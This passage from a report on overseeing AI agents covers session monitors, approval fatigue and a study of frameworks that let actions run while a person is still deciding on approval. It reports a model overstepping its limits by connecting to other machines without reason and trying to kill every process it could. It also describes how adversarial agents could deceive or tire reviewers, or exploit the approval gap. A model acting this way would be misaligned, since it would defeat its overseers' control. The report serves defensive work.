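OpenAI then repeated a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses minor. In one, the model connected to other machines without a good reason. In another, it tried to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, but the command timed out. The outcome could have been worse if the command had run, so OpenAI's "minor" rating partly reflects luck.

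OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the model didn't always attempt the same unwanted action again. OpenAI says the first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, but doesn't report how often the monitor raised false alarms.

A session monitor reduces harm that takes many steps. If an agent is copying 3,000 customer records one at a time and the monitor pauses it after 200, the other 2,800 stay private. But when a single message can cause the harm, it still needs a check before it goes out.

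### The case against blocking

Blocking slows work down, which can make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode without restrictions or write very broad exceptions. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that began with the word "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the agent had permission to act without asking.

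Approval is worth much more for some of the five types of action above than for others, so a company can reduce the number of requests by dropping those about drafts and keeping those about permissions.

A more serious objection is that people may approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Partly for this reason, the company made automated review the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, it also replaced one routine request in each session with a dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Automated review caught 89%.

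Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic sells the automated reviewer. Still, such a low catch rate would reverse the decision in the second invented case. Before counting the reviewer's time, blocking would add \$6.40 to the expected loss of each action if $b$ were 0.136 instead of 0.70, whereas it would be worth up to \$69 if $b$ were 0.89. Whether blocking is better than checking afterwards can therefore depend entirely on the reviewer.

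More requests can also mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. If the reviewer has two hours a day, each request gets 24 minutes in the first system and about 14 seconds in the second, so the reviewer is much more likely to approve a dangerous action in the second. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this kind of overload can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

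*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that companies rotate reviewers between tasks, watch for signs of careless approval, add deliberate friction and bar people from reviewing work whose approval benefits them. A developer waiting to finish a task has more reason to click "approve" than a colleague from another team. Some systems let the reviewer do more than accept or refuse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person who changes the details of an action before it runs.

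The request should also describe the action's effect. A user who sees only a command to run a setup script learns almost nothing about what it will do, because the script can contain any code. People can judge a description such as "This will delete 340 files, of which 12 have no backup", provided that a program outside the agent's control calculates the numbers.

An adversarial agent can also try to deceive the reviewer. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks meant to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Blocking is particularly weak here because harmful and harmless actions can look identical before they run, as in the paired EffectMatch tasks. For those actions, it is better to hold back the effect, as EffectMatch does, and release it only after checking the result.

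Automated review can help with the volume of requests, but people are still needed. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes Anthropic's statement that auto mode isn't "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". A person can review carefully when there are few requests, such as three a week about backups.

### Approval steps that don't hold the action

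All of this assumes that nothing happens until the reviewer decides. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested that assumption in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. Five of them let a person approve an action before it runs, and all five failed. When an agent started several actions in the same step, the request for approval paused only its own branch. Another branch could carry out its action while the person was still deciding, so a refusal came too late to stop it. The sixth framework asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

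Answering faster wouldn't have helped. In one demonstration, a real web request went out 512 milliseconds before the scripted refusal. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request but in another branch ran during the pause. The 363 actions that depended on the approval did not, nor did the 331 in later steps of other branches. A developer who tests approval with a single action would therefore see it work.

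Khan then gave four models three tasks that tend to produce this situation. An action took place during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs in which an action went ahead during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The models differed only in how often they started the actions together. Whenever they did, the framework let the action through.

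The problem is probably much less common in everyday use. On a public set of customer-service tasks, two models usually took consequential actions one at a time. But in all 500 runs of tasks with two natural parts, such as releasing software and telling the team, GPT-4o started both actions together. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures. None described an action going ahead while a person was deciding, though users might not notice if this happened. The models in these tests weren't trying to avoid approval, but an adversarial agent that knew about the gap would have a reason to use it.

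Other ways of stopping an agent also had flaws. Two versions of LangGraph repeated finished work when they resumed after an approval, so a payment made before the pause could go out twice. In several frameworks, an action could still take effect after the user cancelled the task.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a small program outside the framework that holds every effect until someone approves or rejects it. It stopped all the unapproved actions in the same 1,200 runs and added about a millisecond to each change. The guarantee applies only if every route to the outside world passes through SoundGate. This is Schneider's condition that the monitor must observe every relevant step. Khan both built and tested the program, so an independent trial would be useful.

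A company can run a basic version of this test itself. It can have the agent request approval for several harmless actions at once, refuse them all, and then check the receiving systems for any that happened anyway.
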